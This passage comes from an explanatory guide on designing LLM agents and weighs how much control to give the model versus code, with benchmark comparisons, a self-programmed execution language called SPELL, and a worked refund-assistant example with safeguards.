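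Qi and colleagues also argue that small errors compound over a long run, as malformed calls do. If an agent makes the right choice 99 percent of the time, only about 37 percent of runs with 100 choices would be free of errors. But this calculation assumes that every error ruins the run. If the agent notices and corrects nine errors out of ten, about 90 percent of runs that long would end without a lasting error. The argument is therefore strongest where errors are hard to see or undo. In Lwin and Kumar's study, failed tests exposed many errors, and model control did not reduce the share of successful translations.

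Qi and colleagues' evidence is suggestive but does not come from a controlled test. Their agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8 percent of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, within 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1 percent on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps, but that run used a different harness, so the gain may come from something other than the fixed loop.

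The evidence that code costs less is much stronger. Code was cheaper in all three comparisons that measured cost, and Schulz and colleagues' script was also about 13 times as fast as their agent. The evidence that code gives more consistent results is weaker. The script's accuracy changed by 0.4 points between rounds and the agent's by 3.5, but two rounds are too few to measure variation well. In Dennis and colleagues' study, the graph's scores varied more than the single prompt's.

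### Self-programmed execution

O'Connor's design gives the model the most control of any described here. The model's reply is itself a program, and it controls what happens next:

1. A short starting program sends the model a prompt.
2. The model replies with a program.
3. The harness runs the program, which can call tools, edit its own text and assemble the context for another model call.
4. If the program calls the model again, the process returns to step 2. Otherwise the run ends.

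The model therefore controls the tools, the stopping point and the whole context. The harness still determines which functions the program can use.

The new context usually contains the old program, and the harness runs all of it. If the old program issued a refund, the customer would get another refund at every step. O'Connor wrote a language called SPELL to prevent this. Only the last expression in a SPELL program can affect the outside world, so earlier calls remain in the text without running again.

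O'Connor compared SPELL with Codex, using GPT-5.4 in both. The model had no training in SPELL and learned it from the prompt.

| Test and effort setting | SPELL | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, medium effort | 171 of 300 | 172 of 300 |
| Programming problems, high effort | 171 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Terminal tasks, high effort | 40 of 80 | 43 of 80 |
| Everyday computer tasks, medium effort | 42.1% | 63.2% |

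On the terminal tasks, SPELL cost about half as much as Codex at high effort. At medium effort, SPELL used 7 million tokens and Codex used 51 million, partly because the model in SPELL removed old tool results from its context. On the everyday computer tasks, SPELL performed worse and cost more. Codex is a mature product that GPT-5.4 may have been trained to use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving the model more freedom.

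GPT-5.4 rarely used that freedom for anything unusual. It mostly wrote an ordinary loop, trimmed its context and combined several tool calls. It tried to delegate work to other agents only twice, and both attempts probably did harm. When O'Connor asked it to organize games between copies of itself, such as an auction, it succeeded in 19 of 24 trials. It could therefore write more elaborate programs but seldom did so on normal tasks, though training might change that.

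### Delegating one decision at a time

Most designs don't need to give the model everything or nothing, because tool choice, stopping and context are separate decisions.

| Decision | Keeping it in code | Leaving it to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool to call | Offer only the tools for the current task | Offer every tool |
| When to stop | End the run once the records show the refund and the email | End it when a reply has no tool call |
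| What stays in the context | Clear old results and pin the user's rules | Let the model choose what to keep |

A programmer can combine these rows in any way. Qi and colleagues let the model choose each action in a search for security flaws but kept the step limit and the stopping checks in code. Anthropic let Opus 4.6 control part of its context by writing code to filter tool results before reading them. This raised accuracy on the same web-search test from 45.3 to 61.6 percent.

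### Three refund assistants

Suppose the shop builds its refund assistant in three ways. The first is the original pipeline. The second is the ten-line loop with the safeguards from earlier sections, including the $100 limit, a check before stopping, and caps on steps and spending. In the third, the model writes a program for each request, and the harness runs it with the same safeguards.

| Problem | Pipeline | Agent with limits | Model-written program |
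|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool or malformed call | Rare after testing | Code blocks malformed calls, but wrong choices remain | One mistake can affect every charge |
| Stopping early | Gone on the planned path | The stopping check catches it | The stopping check catches it |
| Running forever | Gone | The bounds end the run | The bounds must also cover loops inside the program |
| Growing context | Gone | Remains | Smaller, because results can stay out of the context |
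| Unusual requests | Go to the staff | The agent may solve them | The program may solve them |

All three can refund a customer twice after a timeout unless each refund carries an idempotency key. They can also refund a gift card if the list of charges is incomplete.

The model-written program is most attractive for a large job, such as checking Hartley Catering's 3,000 charges. The model might write:

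```
1   for pair in same_amount_pairs(list_charges("Hartley Catering")):
2       refund_charge(pair.second.id, pair.second.amount)
```

The program checks every charge without filling the context, but line 1 compares only the amounts. If the caterer buys the same $60 tray every Friday, the program will refund dozens of genuine purchases before any result reaches the model. The $100 limit won't block them because it applies to each refund separately. The harness could prevent this by first running the program in a mode that only lists the proposed refunds, and by limiting the total refunded per request.

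Testing a program before it handles real requests can catch other mistakes. In *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026), 71 of 371 attempts to write agents for ten specified workflows failed to produce a working agent. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model wrote programs for 400 simple tool-calling tasks, and 384 of the programs worked. The other 16 failed before deployment, so they couldn't mishandle real requests.

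### Matching control to the task

If a programmer can list the steps of a job and the job comes up often enough, writing code for it will usually take fewer tokens than asking the model each time. In *Compiled AI*, writing a program took 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly took 552 tokens per request, so the program used fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests.

Actions that are hard or impossible to undo need a check in code or approval from a person, whether or not the model chose the order of the steps. An agent that looks up the wrong charge can look again, but the shop can't recall an email and may struggle to recover a mistaken refund.

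A shop can give the model more freedom when code can check the result, because the code can reject a bad result before the shop acts on it. This works well for checking an amount of money, but poorly for judging whether a customer deserves an apology.

These properties can favor the model for one part of a job and code for another. When a customer's two charges are on different cards, a programmer may not be able to list the steps for finding them, but the search is harmless and code can check the charges the model finds. Issuing the refund is a known step that is hard to undo. The shop could therefore let the model search and have code issue the refund.

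The division of control can also change over time. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) turns successful agent runs into fixed workflows. It puts token use per job at 10,000 to 50,000 when agents direct the job, 1,000 to 5,000 when a model handles only certain stages, and zero when code handles everything. If most two-card refunds in the shop's traces follow the same few calls, a programmer can add that path to the pipeline and leave the cases that still don't fit to the agent.
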